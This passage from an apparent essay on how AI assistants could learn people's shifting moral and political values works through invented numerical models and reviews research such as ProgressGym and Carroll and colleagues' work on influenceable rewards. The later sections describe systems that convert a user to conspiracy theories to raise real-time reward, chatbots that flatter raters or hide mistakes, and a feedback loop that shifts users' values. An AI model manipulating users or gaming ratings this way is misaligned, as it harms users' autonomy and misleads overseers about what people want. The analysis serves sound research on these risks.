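A change in a person's choices, like the choices themselves, can have more than one explanation. In the earlier example, a donor chooses between famine relief and her regimental fund, which rates 3 higher on loyalty and 2 lower on care. With her original weights of 1.0 on care and 0.5 on loyalty, the log-odds that she picks the fund are 0.5 × 3 − 1.0 × 2 = −0.5, a probability of 38 per cent. Her party then runs a campaign about honouring veterans, and afterwards she picks the fund 73 per cent of the time, or log-odds of 1. These numbers are all invented. At least three explanations fit the change.

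Her weight on loyalty may have risen from 0.5 to 1.0, giving log-odds of 1.0 × 3 − 2 = 1. Or her weights may be the same, but the party now presents the fund as a test of loyalty to the country, so she sees a difference of 6 on loyalty instead of 3, giving 0.5 × 6 − 2 = 1. Or her weights and perceptions may both be the same, but the fund publishes its donors' names, and being on the list now shows which side she is on. If that is worth 1.5 to her, the log-odds are 0.5 × 3 − 2 + 1.5 = 1.

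As with Rosa's gift to the veterans, more choices of the same kind would not separate these explanations. It would help to see her make the same choice of charity anonymously, or make a choice that has nothing to do with the party. In one such choice, she can go to an old friend's court hearing (loyalty 2, care 0) or work a shift at a food bank (loyalty 0, care 1). The table shows how likely she is to make each choice.

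| | Before the campaign | Loyalty weight rose | Party redefined the fund | Signals allegiance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives to the fund publicly | 38% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Gives to the fund anonymously | 38% | 73% | 73% | 38% |
| Goes to the friend's hearing | 50% | 73% | 50% | 50% |

Anonymous gifts identify signalling, and the court hearing separates a higher weight on loyalty from a redefined fund, but both tests require many choices. Suppose that her loyalty weight did rise and that all three explanations seemed equally likely at first. On average, it would take about 12 anonymous gifts to make a higher weight 20 times as probable as signalling, and about 27 decisions like the one about the hearing to make it 20 times as probable as redefinition. Few people face that many such decisions, so a machine that only watches may need years to observe enough of them. A machine that can ask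 about hypothetical cases could gather the answers in an afternoon, but she might answer as she would like to see herself.

Her change may also combine all three. The three kinds of choice are still enough to tell them apart if her weight on care and the noise in her choices stay fixed. Her decisions about hearings reveal her weight on loyalty. Given that weight, her anonymous gifts show how much loyalty she sees in the fund, and the difference between her public and anonymous gifts shows how much she values signalling.

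This calculation assumes that loyalty to a friend and loyalty to one's country share one weight. If they have separate weights, as Zakharin and Bates's analysis of the MFQ suggests, we can't learn anything from the hearing about her loyalty to her country. Her gifts then depend only on the weight she gives that loyalty multiplied by how much of it she sees in the fund, so doubling either has the same effect. To tell the two apart, we would also need to see her choose whether to give to a patriotic cause that the party has never mentioned. A higher weight would make her give more to that cause, but redefining the regimental fund would not.

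Knowing that signalling is worth 1.5 to her does not settle how the machine should act. She may want to belong to her party as much as she wants anything else, in which case the machine should help her do so. Or she may feel pressured to signal, and be relieved to have an assistant that gives her money to famine relief. Her gifts would be the same in both cases, so again the machine needs an assumption about what counts as a value, or she has to say which is true.

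### Morals and ideology as a linked pair

The three explanations treat the donor's change as a single event. Over a lifetime, morals and politics may keep influencing each other, as some of the panel studies suggest. Let m be a person's score on the binding foundations and p their conservatism, both in standard deviations from the average. Suppose that from one step to the next:

next m = 0.5m + 0.15p

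next p = 0.1m + 0.95p

The coefficients are invented but close to the Australian estimates. The table shows what these equations predict for two people. One starts with average politics and a moral score one standard deviation above average, and the other starts with an average moral score and politics one standard deviation to the right of average.

| Step | Moral start: m | Moral start: p | Political start: m | Political start: p |
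|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.78 |

By the tenth step, each person's m is about 0.31 times their p. Their scores differ in size but don't reveal whether the process began with morals or with politics.

To find out what lasts, we can look for combinations of m and p that keep their proportions, so that one step multiplies both by the same rate r. This requires 0.5m + 0.15p = rm and 0.1m + 0.95p = rp. Rearranging and eliminating m and p gives:

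(0.5 − r)(0.95 − r) = 0.15 × 0.1

The solutions are about 0.98 and 0.47. A combination halves in about 36 steps at the first rate and in about one step at the second. In the slow combination, m is about 0.31 times p, as in the last row of the table.

Two quantities calculated from a person's scores show what this means for a learner:

p + 0.21m, which is multiplied by 0.98 at each step

m − 0.31p, which is multiplied by 0.47 at each step

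If a step is two years, as in the Australian survey, the first quantity takes more than 70 years to halve. A machine could learn it once and rely on it for most of a person's life, so two-way influence does not by itself rule out a stable target. But ideology counts almost five times as much as morals in that quantity. The second quantity is how far someone's morals depart from what we would expect from their politics, given the slow combination. It is more distinctively moral, but it halves within two years.

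Ideology dominates in this example because it is much more stable than the moral score m. Part of that difference in the Australian data may arise because the moral questionnaire is noisier. If each score kept 0.9 of its value at each step and added 0.05 of the other, the slow combination would contain morals and politics in equal parts and would halve in about 13 steps. If the two stabilities were swapped, morals would dominate.

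A mostly political combination can also have a moral origin. Suppose someone starts with average scores on both measures, and their temperament adds 0.1 to m at every step. After 10 steps, m is 0.23 and p is 0.14. After 20 steps they are about equal, and if the process ran forever, m would settle at 0.5 and p at 1.0. The person ends up further from the average in politics than in morals, although the only lasting influence on them was moral. This happens because shifts in ideology fade so slowly that the effects of small moral influences accumulate.

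That case also differs from the others in a way a machine could detect, because with a constant push m − 0.31p settles at about 0.19 instead of fading to zero. If a person's morals stay for many years on the same side of what their politics predicts, something distinctively moral about them lasts.

### What repeated measurement can recover

Just as a stable score may be mostly political, an unstable one may hide something that lasts. If people's answers fluctuate independently around a settled level, as in the settled-dispositions model, the retest correlation is the settled level's share of the variation in a single score. Averaging k measurements leaves the settled level alone and divides the variance of the fluctuations by k, so:

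settled share of the average = k × retest correlation / (1 + (k − 1) × retest correlation)

The Australians' answers had an average retest correlation of .33. If those answers fluctuated in this way, the settled share would be .33 for one measurement, .66 for an average of four and .83 for an average of ten. The average of ten poor measurements would then be better than one measurement from the standard MFQ, whose retest correlations over a few weeks are around .7. So a person can have a firm and learnable level of concern for loyalty even when the retest correlation is low.

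Averaging removes only errors that differ from one measurement to the next. If the donor signals allegiance with every public gift, averaging a thousand gifts gives a very precise estimate of a mixture of loyalty and signalling. Similarly, if a man always gives high ratings, his average will be too high.

Averaging also makes a moral score more political if morals and ideology are linked as above. For someone who starts at 1 on both measures, the slow combination accounts for about 35 per cent of their moral score at the start but about 73 per cent of their average over the first ten rounds, because the distinctively moral part has mostly faded by the third or fourth. Averaging to remove noise would therefore also remove much of what distinguishes this person's morals from their politics. To check for this, the machine should average m − 0.31p, or a similar difference estimated from real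 data, as well as m.

Averaging works worst if there is no settled level to find. Suppose a person's concern for loyalty drifts, moving at each step by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2, and never tends to return. Each measurement has an error with a standard deviation of 1. If a machine estimates the person's current concern by averaging the latest n measurements, the variance of its error is:

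1/n + 0.2² × (n − 1)(2n − 1)/(6n)

The first term is noise, which shrinks as n grows. The second comes from including old measurements of a person who has since changed, and it grows with n. The table gives the typical size of the error, which is the square root of this variance.

| Measurements averaged | Typical error without drift | Typical error with drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
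| 9 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.15 |

With this much drift, it is best to average about the latest nine measurements, and averaging 100 is worse than using the latest one alone. In general, the best number is roughly √3 times the standard deviation of the noise, divided by the standard deviation of the drift. If the drift were ten times smaller, at 0.02 a step, the machine should average about the latest 87.

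A machine would therefore need to know how fast someone drifts before it could decide how much of their past to use, and that rate is hard to estimate from one person's record. With a drift of 0.2, the difference between two measurements taken ten steps apart has a variance of 2.4, compared with 2.0 from noise alone. Detecting that gap in a single person would take a very long record, much of which would be out of date by the time it was long enough. The machine would do better to start from the rate of drift that researchers find in panels of many people, and adjust it for each person as evidence comes in.

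## Ways to learn changing values, and the risk of changing them

Suppose Leon belongs to a party that has long been relaxed about policing and patriotism. The party then elects a new leader who campaigns for order and national loyalty, and over the following year Leon's average score on the binding foundations rises from 2.0 to 3.0 on the MFQ's scale of 0 to 5. Leon uses an AI assistant that drafts his letters, picks his news and suggests charities. The assistant's designers need a rule for how it should respond to the change.

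Leon may have reconsidered what he owes his country, he may be repeating what his party now says, or he may be reacting to a burglary at his house. Researchers have proposed several ways to handle such changes, and each works well under some of these explanations and badly under others.

### Giving recent choices more weight

The simplest rule is to let old evidence fade. Keswani and colleagues mention a method of this kind by Son and colleagues, which gives a person's latest choices more weight in training. A basic version updates the estimate of Leon's score with each new reading:

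new estimate = 0.8 × old estimate + 0.2 × latest reading

If the estimate starts at 2.0 and every later reading is 3.0, it reaches 2.20 after one reading, 2.49 after three and 2.89 after ten. In the long run it is about as steady as a plain average of the latest nine readings. New readings also continue to affect it, however many came before.

The rule assumes that a person's later values are a better guide than earlier ones. Its big advantage is that the designer doesn't have to know why or when Leon changed. If he has changed for good, the assistant eventually learns his new values.

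But the assistant also follows him if the change is campaign enthusiasm. Suppose his readings fall back to 2.0 after three rounds. Three rounds later the estimate is still 2.25, and the assistant has meanwhile acted on a view he held for a few months. If his party reverses course every few years and he changes his views with it, the assistant will follow him each time.

Some methods give later choices more weight for a better reason, which is that people may still be learning what they want while they choose. Keswani and colleagues describe systems that model people this way. If Leon had never thought much about policing, his later choices could be better informed. This is less plausible if he had a considered view and dropped it when the leadership changed.

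### Treating change as noise

A designer could instead assume that Leon's values are fixed and that his inconsistent choices are mistakes. In a simple version, some share of recorded choices are slips, in which the person picked the option they did not really favour. If e is that share, then:

observed rate = e + (1 − 2e) × true rate

Suppose Leon picked the option that favoured loyalty or authority in 40 per cent of 200 choices before the leadership change, and in 60 per cent of 50 choices after it. The rate across all 250 choices is 44 per cent. If the designer assumes that 10 per cent of choices are slips, the estimated true rate is (.44 − .10)/.80, or about 43 per cent. The same correction gives 38 per cent for the early choices alone and 63 per cent for the late ones, so pooling all the choices raises the assistant's estimate only from 38 to 43 per cent.

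Ignoring changes in values makes most sense over short periods, because people have little time to rethink them in a few days. It also keeps Leon's assistant from adopting every new party line before he has had time to think about it.

The main objection is that random slips should not all go the same way. If Leon's true habits had stayed the same, the chance of his picking the binding option at least 30 times out of 50 would be less than 1 per cent. The assistant can therefore tell that something has changed, but not whether it was his values. If it keeps treating the change as noise, it may be serving values he no longer holds.

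Keswani and colleagues conclude that designers should reweight choices when a change is legitimate and use noise-resistant training when it is random. This advice is sensible, but designers can follow it only if they already know which kind of change occurred.

### Predicting where values are going

Both of those rules are based on the past. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that systems learn how moral views develop and anticipate the next step. The researchers fear that AI systems trained on present opinion will reinforce present moral mistakes, just as a system trained on the opinions of 1700 might have defended slavery.

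Qiu and colleagues collected 38 gigabytes of books, legal texts, newspapers and speeches from 1221 to 2022. They used these texts to retrain two sizes of Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, for each of nine centuries. The resulting 18 models stand in for the people of their time. To compare the models' values, the researchers asked them 5,104 questions, some based on the MFQ, and condensed the answers into 19 scores.

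They then set three tasks. In Follow, a learning system receives preferences from each century in turn and has to match that century's values. In Predict, its score depends on how closely it matches the values of later centuries. In Coevolve, the system also influences the simulated humans it learns from, because its output retrains the model that represents them. The score depends on how closely the simulated humans' values come to match those of later centuries.

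Some of the systems they tested retrained on the newest preferences. Others extended the trend in past preferences and trained on the forecast. Each used either RLHF, which first trains a separate model of people's preferences, or direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the comparisons directly. The table gives the better score where they tried two variants. Higher scores are better, and they are comparable only within a task.

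| Task and training method | Newest preferences | First-order forecast | Second-order forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow, RLHF | 4.3 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Follow, DPO | 7.0 | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| Predict, RLHF | 23.3 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Predict, DPO | 31.7 | 31.3 | 30.1 |
| Coevolve, RLHF | 38.6 | Failed | Failed |
| Coevolve, DPO | 36.7 | 36.5 | 39.0 |

Forecasting did not clearly help, even in Predict, the task that most calls for it. The best result there came from a DPO system that used only the newest preferences. Forecasts improved the RLHF systems, but not enough to match DPO. In Coevolve, forecasting with RLHF damaged the models so badly that they could no longer follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and acknowledge that their historical models reflect past values only to a limited extent. The texts are also overwhelmingly in English.

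Forecasting would do poorly with Leon because it would extend the party's single change of course into a trend. Suppose his last three readings are 2.0, 2.0 and 3.0. A straight line through the last two predicts 4.0 next. A curve through all three predicts 5.0, the top of the scale, and then 8.0, which is off the scale.

There is still a case for forecasting, because it at least offers a way to get beyond present opinion. A system that tracked Leon's values perfectly would share all his moral blind spots, and if most people have the same ones, better measurement won't reveal them.

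I don't think forecasting is a reliable way to learn changing values, because later values may be worse. Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as neutral about the direction of moral progress, yet their Predict and Coevolve tasks both count closeness to the values of later centuries as success. If Leon's country is sliding towards authoritarian rule and his assistant follows an accurate forecast, it will adopt authoritarian values before the country does. How a whole society changes over a century may also be a poor guide to how one man changes over a year.

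### Asking people about their own changes

Keswani and colleagues think systems need to know people's reasons as well as their choices. The assistant could ask Leon what changed his mind, whether he would keep his new view if the party dropped it, and whether he wants his donations to reflect it. If he says that working with victims of crime convinced him, that is a reason to follow the change. If he says he is backing the party until the election, the assistant could help him campaign without changing its long-term estimate of his values.

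So a few answers could separate explanations that would otherwise take dozens of well-chosen decisions to tell apart. Asking Leon also leaves the judgment to him. Keswani and colleagues connect this with trust, since people have more reason to trust a system when they understand and agree with its reasoning.

The approach assumes that people know why they changed, or can work it out. Leon is unlikely to say that he cares more about authority because his party told him to, even if that is the reason. In the kidney trial, people's accounts of their own decisions did not always match the models of their choices.

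A deeper problem is that people who have changed tend to approve of the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. Asking her what she wants does not settle which request the assistant should follow, because she has given two clear, conflicting answers.

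Leon could say in advance which changes he would accept. He might tell the assistant to follow him if he changes his mind after hearing both sides, but to wait until after the election if he changes it during a campaign. This would help in easy cases, but in hard ones Leon may later reject the conditions he set earlier, and somebody still has to decide whether the assistant should follow his earlier or later wishes.

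Questions may be worth asking even if the answers are unreliable. Delacroix argues that people who leave moral decisions to machines could lose, through disuse, the ability to question their own practices. She wants decision-support systems to challenge their users regularly. An assistant that asked Leon why he had switched charities would at least make him think of a reason. Her argument is philosophical, without data. A pointed question about his party could just as easily make him defensive.

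### Following norms for a role

All these approaches look for the right preference to follow. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target. They say that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and may have no common scale for trading those values off. When a person's preferences change or differ between situations, it is unclear what matching them would mean.

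They propose that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A narrow system would follow criteria for its task, and a general assistant would follow an ideal of a good assistant.

When a client wants to change his will, a good solicitor makes sure nobody is pressing him, explains the consequences and then does as he asks. She doesn't need a theory of why he wants the change. By the same standard, Leon's assistant would redirect his donations when he told it to, but not because his binding score had gone up. Nor would it choose his news to strengthen or reverse the shift.

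This approach is attractive because a change in Leon's values no longer changes the assistant's purpose. The assistant still needs to know what he wants in order to help him, but it uses his preferences as information within its role. A mistaken estimate of his concern for authority also does less harm if the assistant needs his instruction before acting on it.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up this argument and applies it to chatbot training. A rater's comparison of two answers is better understood as a judgment of how well each meets a standard for that context, such as helpfulness, than as evidence of what end users want. But standard training fixes those judgments at the time developers collect them, so the chatbot keeps relying on them while its users and the world change. The norms for a role can also go out of date.

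The main objection is that people disagree about norms for the same reasons they disagree about everything else. Someone who cares a lot about authority may think a good assistant should refuse to help a teenager deceive his parents. Someone who gives more weight to care and fairness may first want to know what the parents are like. If parties take sides on such questions, the negotiation over norms will bring back the political differences that the approach was meant to avoid. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that people's values conflict and look to agreement-based procedures to deal with it. They present their paper as a research agenda and do not claim a decisive argument for any part of it.

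### When the system can change the person

So far Leon's party has changed him, and the assistant has only had to respond. But the assistant also picks his news, so it can change him too. Carroll and colleagues formally modelled this situation.

Their model extends the standard description of a decision problem in reinforcement learning. At each step there is a situation s, an action a by the system, and a state of mind θ (the Greek letter theta), which covers anything that affects how the person judges things, including preferences, beliefs and moods. The situation, the action and the state of mind together determine how likely each next situation and each next state of mind is. The person's rating of a step is:

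R_θ(s, a, next s)

The standard problem has a single reward function R, but this one has a reward function for each state of mind, so the same step can have several ratings. If one way of acting is best according to every state of mind the person could reach, the system should act that way. Otherwise the problem is what Carroll and colleagues call normatively ambiguous, and someone has to choose which state of mind's ratings count.

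In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At the next step, he is a conspiracy theorist if it showed them and his ordinary self if it didn't. He rates each action as follows.

| | System leaves him alone | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Bob starts as his ordinary self. Suppose the system plans three steps ahead and tries to maximize the sum of the ratings he gives at each step. Leaving him alone scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Showing him conspiracy theories every time scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, because he hates the first one but has become a believer by the second. The system therefore converts him. Over n steps, the totals are 10n for leaving him alone and 100n − 200 for converting him, so converting him scores higher whenever the system plans at least three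 steps ahead.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an aligned system should maximize. The table shows what each implies for Bob over three steps.

| Definition | Whose ratings count | Result for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each step | Converts him, 100 against 30 | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end, applied to every step | Converts him, 300 against 30 | Ignores what he thought before |
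| Initial reward | Bob's at the start, applied to every step | Leaves him alone | Locks in whatever he starts with |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have without the system | Leaves him alone | Can still push people into lives they come to hate |
| Constrained real-time | Bob's at each step, with no influence allowed | Leaves him alone | Rules out useful influence |
| Myopic reward | Bob's now, ignoring the future | Leaves him alone | Permits influence that pays at once |
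| Privileged reward | Those of one chosen state of mind | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Those of every reachable state of mind | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

Under ParetoUD, the system may act only if every state of mind the person could reach rates the results at least as highly as those of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, the system must pick one that can't be improved for one state of mind without making it worse for another. Any policy that shows Bob conspiracy theories fails the test, because Bob in his ordinary state of mind prefers that the system do nothing.

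Under several definitions, the system leaves Bob alone, but most of these definitions fail in other cases. For example, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, then under the initial-reward definition it would keep him one. If he recovered anyway, the system would try to convert him back.

Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek longs to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. Without help, he never tries. His AI assistant could motivate him, but he would come to loathe the life, rating each further step at −10. Under the initial-reward definition, the assistant pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. The natural-shifts definition gives the same result, because without the assistant he would have gone on longing to be a poet.

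Myopic systems have a different weakness, which is that they ignore delayed harm. A myopic system will show clickbait that gets a reader's attention now, even if it makes him trust the site less later. A system that plans further ahead may not show it, but it also has more ways to influence people and more time to benefit from doing so. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for simple cases in which one irreversible change is possible. If the person's long-run average rating can be higher after the change than the best achievable without it, a system that maximizes real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

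That leaves the two cautious definitions, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD. To show the drawback of caution, Carroll and colleagues give another example with exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she hates when she is tired. Once she has energy, she is glad of the nudges and thinks the trainer should give them even when she doesn't want them. Under ParetoUD, the trainer should do nothing, just as the other system should leave Bob alone.

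Many people will feel that the trainer should nudge Diana and that nobody should convert Bob, though Carroll and colleagues concede that nudging Diana may be paternalistic. The ratings and the way states of mind change are identical in the two cases, so no rule that uses only those can give both answers. A designer who wants to treat the cases differently has to judge which kinds of influence are morally acceptable.

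I find this argument convincing, although the examples are tiny and the ratings are invented. The real-time definition also adds up ratings from different states of mind, which assumes that 10 points mean the same to ordinary Bob as to Bob the conspiracy theorist, an assumption Carroll and colleagues question. They also assume that the designer already knows every reward function and how the person moves between them. Real designers would have to learn all this from behaviour, which makes their task harder.

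If Leon's party would have changed him anyway, the natural-shifts definition lets the assistant follow that change without being rewarded for adding to it. But the designer would have to know what Leon would be like if he had never used the assistant, and the definition counts the party's influence as natural even if the party lied to him. ParetoUD would probably let the assistant draft letters that both the old and the new Leon approve of, but stop it from moving money between causes on which they disagree.

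Carroll and colleagues also compare existing systems with these definitions. Recommendation systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximize clicks come closest to real-time reward, since people click according to their state of mind at the time. Standard RLHF resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. A chatbot can then get a higher rating by flattering the rater or hiding its mistakes. These comparisons are loose and depend on simplified accounts of how developers train their systems.

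### Evidence that AI systems change views

A system with an incentive to influence people may not succeed. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, who found that writing with the help of an opinionated language model affected people's views. Carroll and colleagues cite clickbait and flattering chatbots as documented behaviour that fits their analysis. Those cases show what systems do to win attention and approval, but not that anyone's political views changed. The argument here that ranked feeds would shift political views therefore rests on incentives. Measuring the size of any shift would require experiments that randomly assign people to different feeds.

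The most direct evidence on morals is the small chatbot experiment whose effects lasted about two weeks. It measured answers to moral dilemmas, so it does not show that anyone's moral foundations changed.

Jansson and Strimling did use the MFQ, but their written arguments changed people's opinions on issues and did not detectably change average foundation scores. So neither experiment shows a system changing moral foundations. A chatbot might well change what Leon thinks about a policing bill without changing how much he cares about authority.

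### The feedback loop

If AI systems change people, they could create a feedback loop. A system might shift its users' political views, which would then shift their moral judgments. If developers trained the next system on those judgments, it could push users further in the same direction. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
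| AI system shifts political views | An experiment on writing with an opinionated model; theoretical incentives for feeds | Some support for views on an issue, conjecture for lasting allegiance |
| Political views shift moral judgments | Panel studies with disputed results | Partly supported |
| AI system shifts moral judgments directly | The chatbot experiment on dilemmas | Supported over two weeks in a small sample |
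| Judgments become training data | Ordinary practice in RLHF | Supported |
| Retrained system pushes further the same way | Assumptions about incentives | Conjecture |

ProgressGym's Coevolve task simulates influence in both directions by training one language model on another's output. This makes it useful for comparing training methods, but it can't measure how much real people change when they talk to a chatbot.

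Even if every link held, the loop would not have to run away. Suppose the assistant's output has a moral slant one point higher than Leon's score. After each round of use, Leon moves a share a of the way towards the assistant, and retraining moves the assistant a share b of the way towards Leon. They eventually meet, and by then Leon has moved:

a / (a + b) × the original gap

If Leon moves 2 per cent of the way towards the assistant each round and the assistant moves 50 per cent of the way towards him, he ends up about 0.04 points from where he started. If both move at the same rate, they meet in the middle. If the developers never retrain the assistant, Leon eventually moves the full point to the assistant's position. In this simple case, learning from Leon protects him from the assistant's influence.

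The danger comes from amplification. Suppose that users give better ratings to an assistant that expresses their views a little more strongly than they hold them, so that training always leaves it half a point beyond Leon. He still moves only 2 per cent of the way towards it each round, or 0.01 points, but the gap now never closes, so after 100 rounds he has moved a full point and is still moving. Real-time reward gives a reason to expect this wherever people with stronger views are easier to please.

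A system with many users would also learn from their pooled judgments, so it would settle near the average user. People with unusual morals would have the furthest to move to match it. A religious minority with a strong sense of purity, for example, might slowly come to sound like everyone else, and the developers would see this as growing agreement about values.

Regular retraining would not detect the problem because, as Carroll and colleagues note, someone whom a system has already influenced may sincerely ask it to carry on. To find out whether an assistant is changing its users, its developers would have to randomly assign some of them a version with less power over what they read and give the rest the ordinary version. They would need to measure both groups' politics, foundation scores and moral choices before the users start and for some years afterwards. If the groups' results diverge,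 the difference in what they read is changing people's values, and the developers should not treat the latest judgments of those using the ordinary version as independent evidence of what people want.
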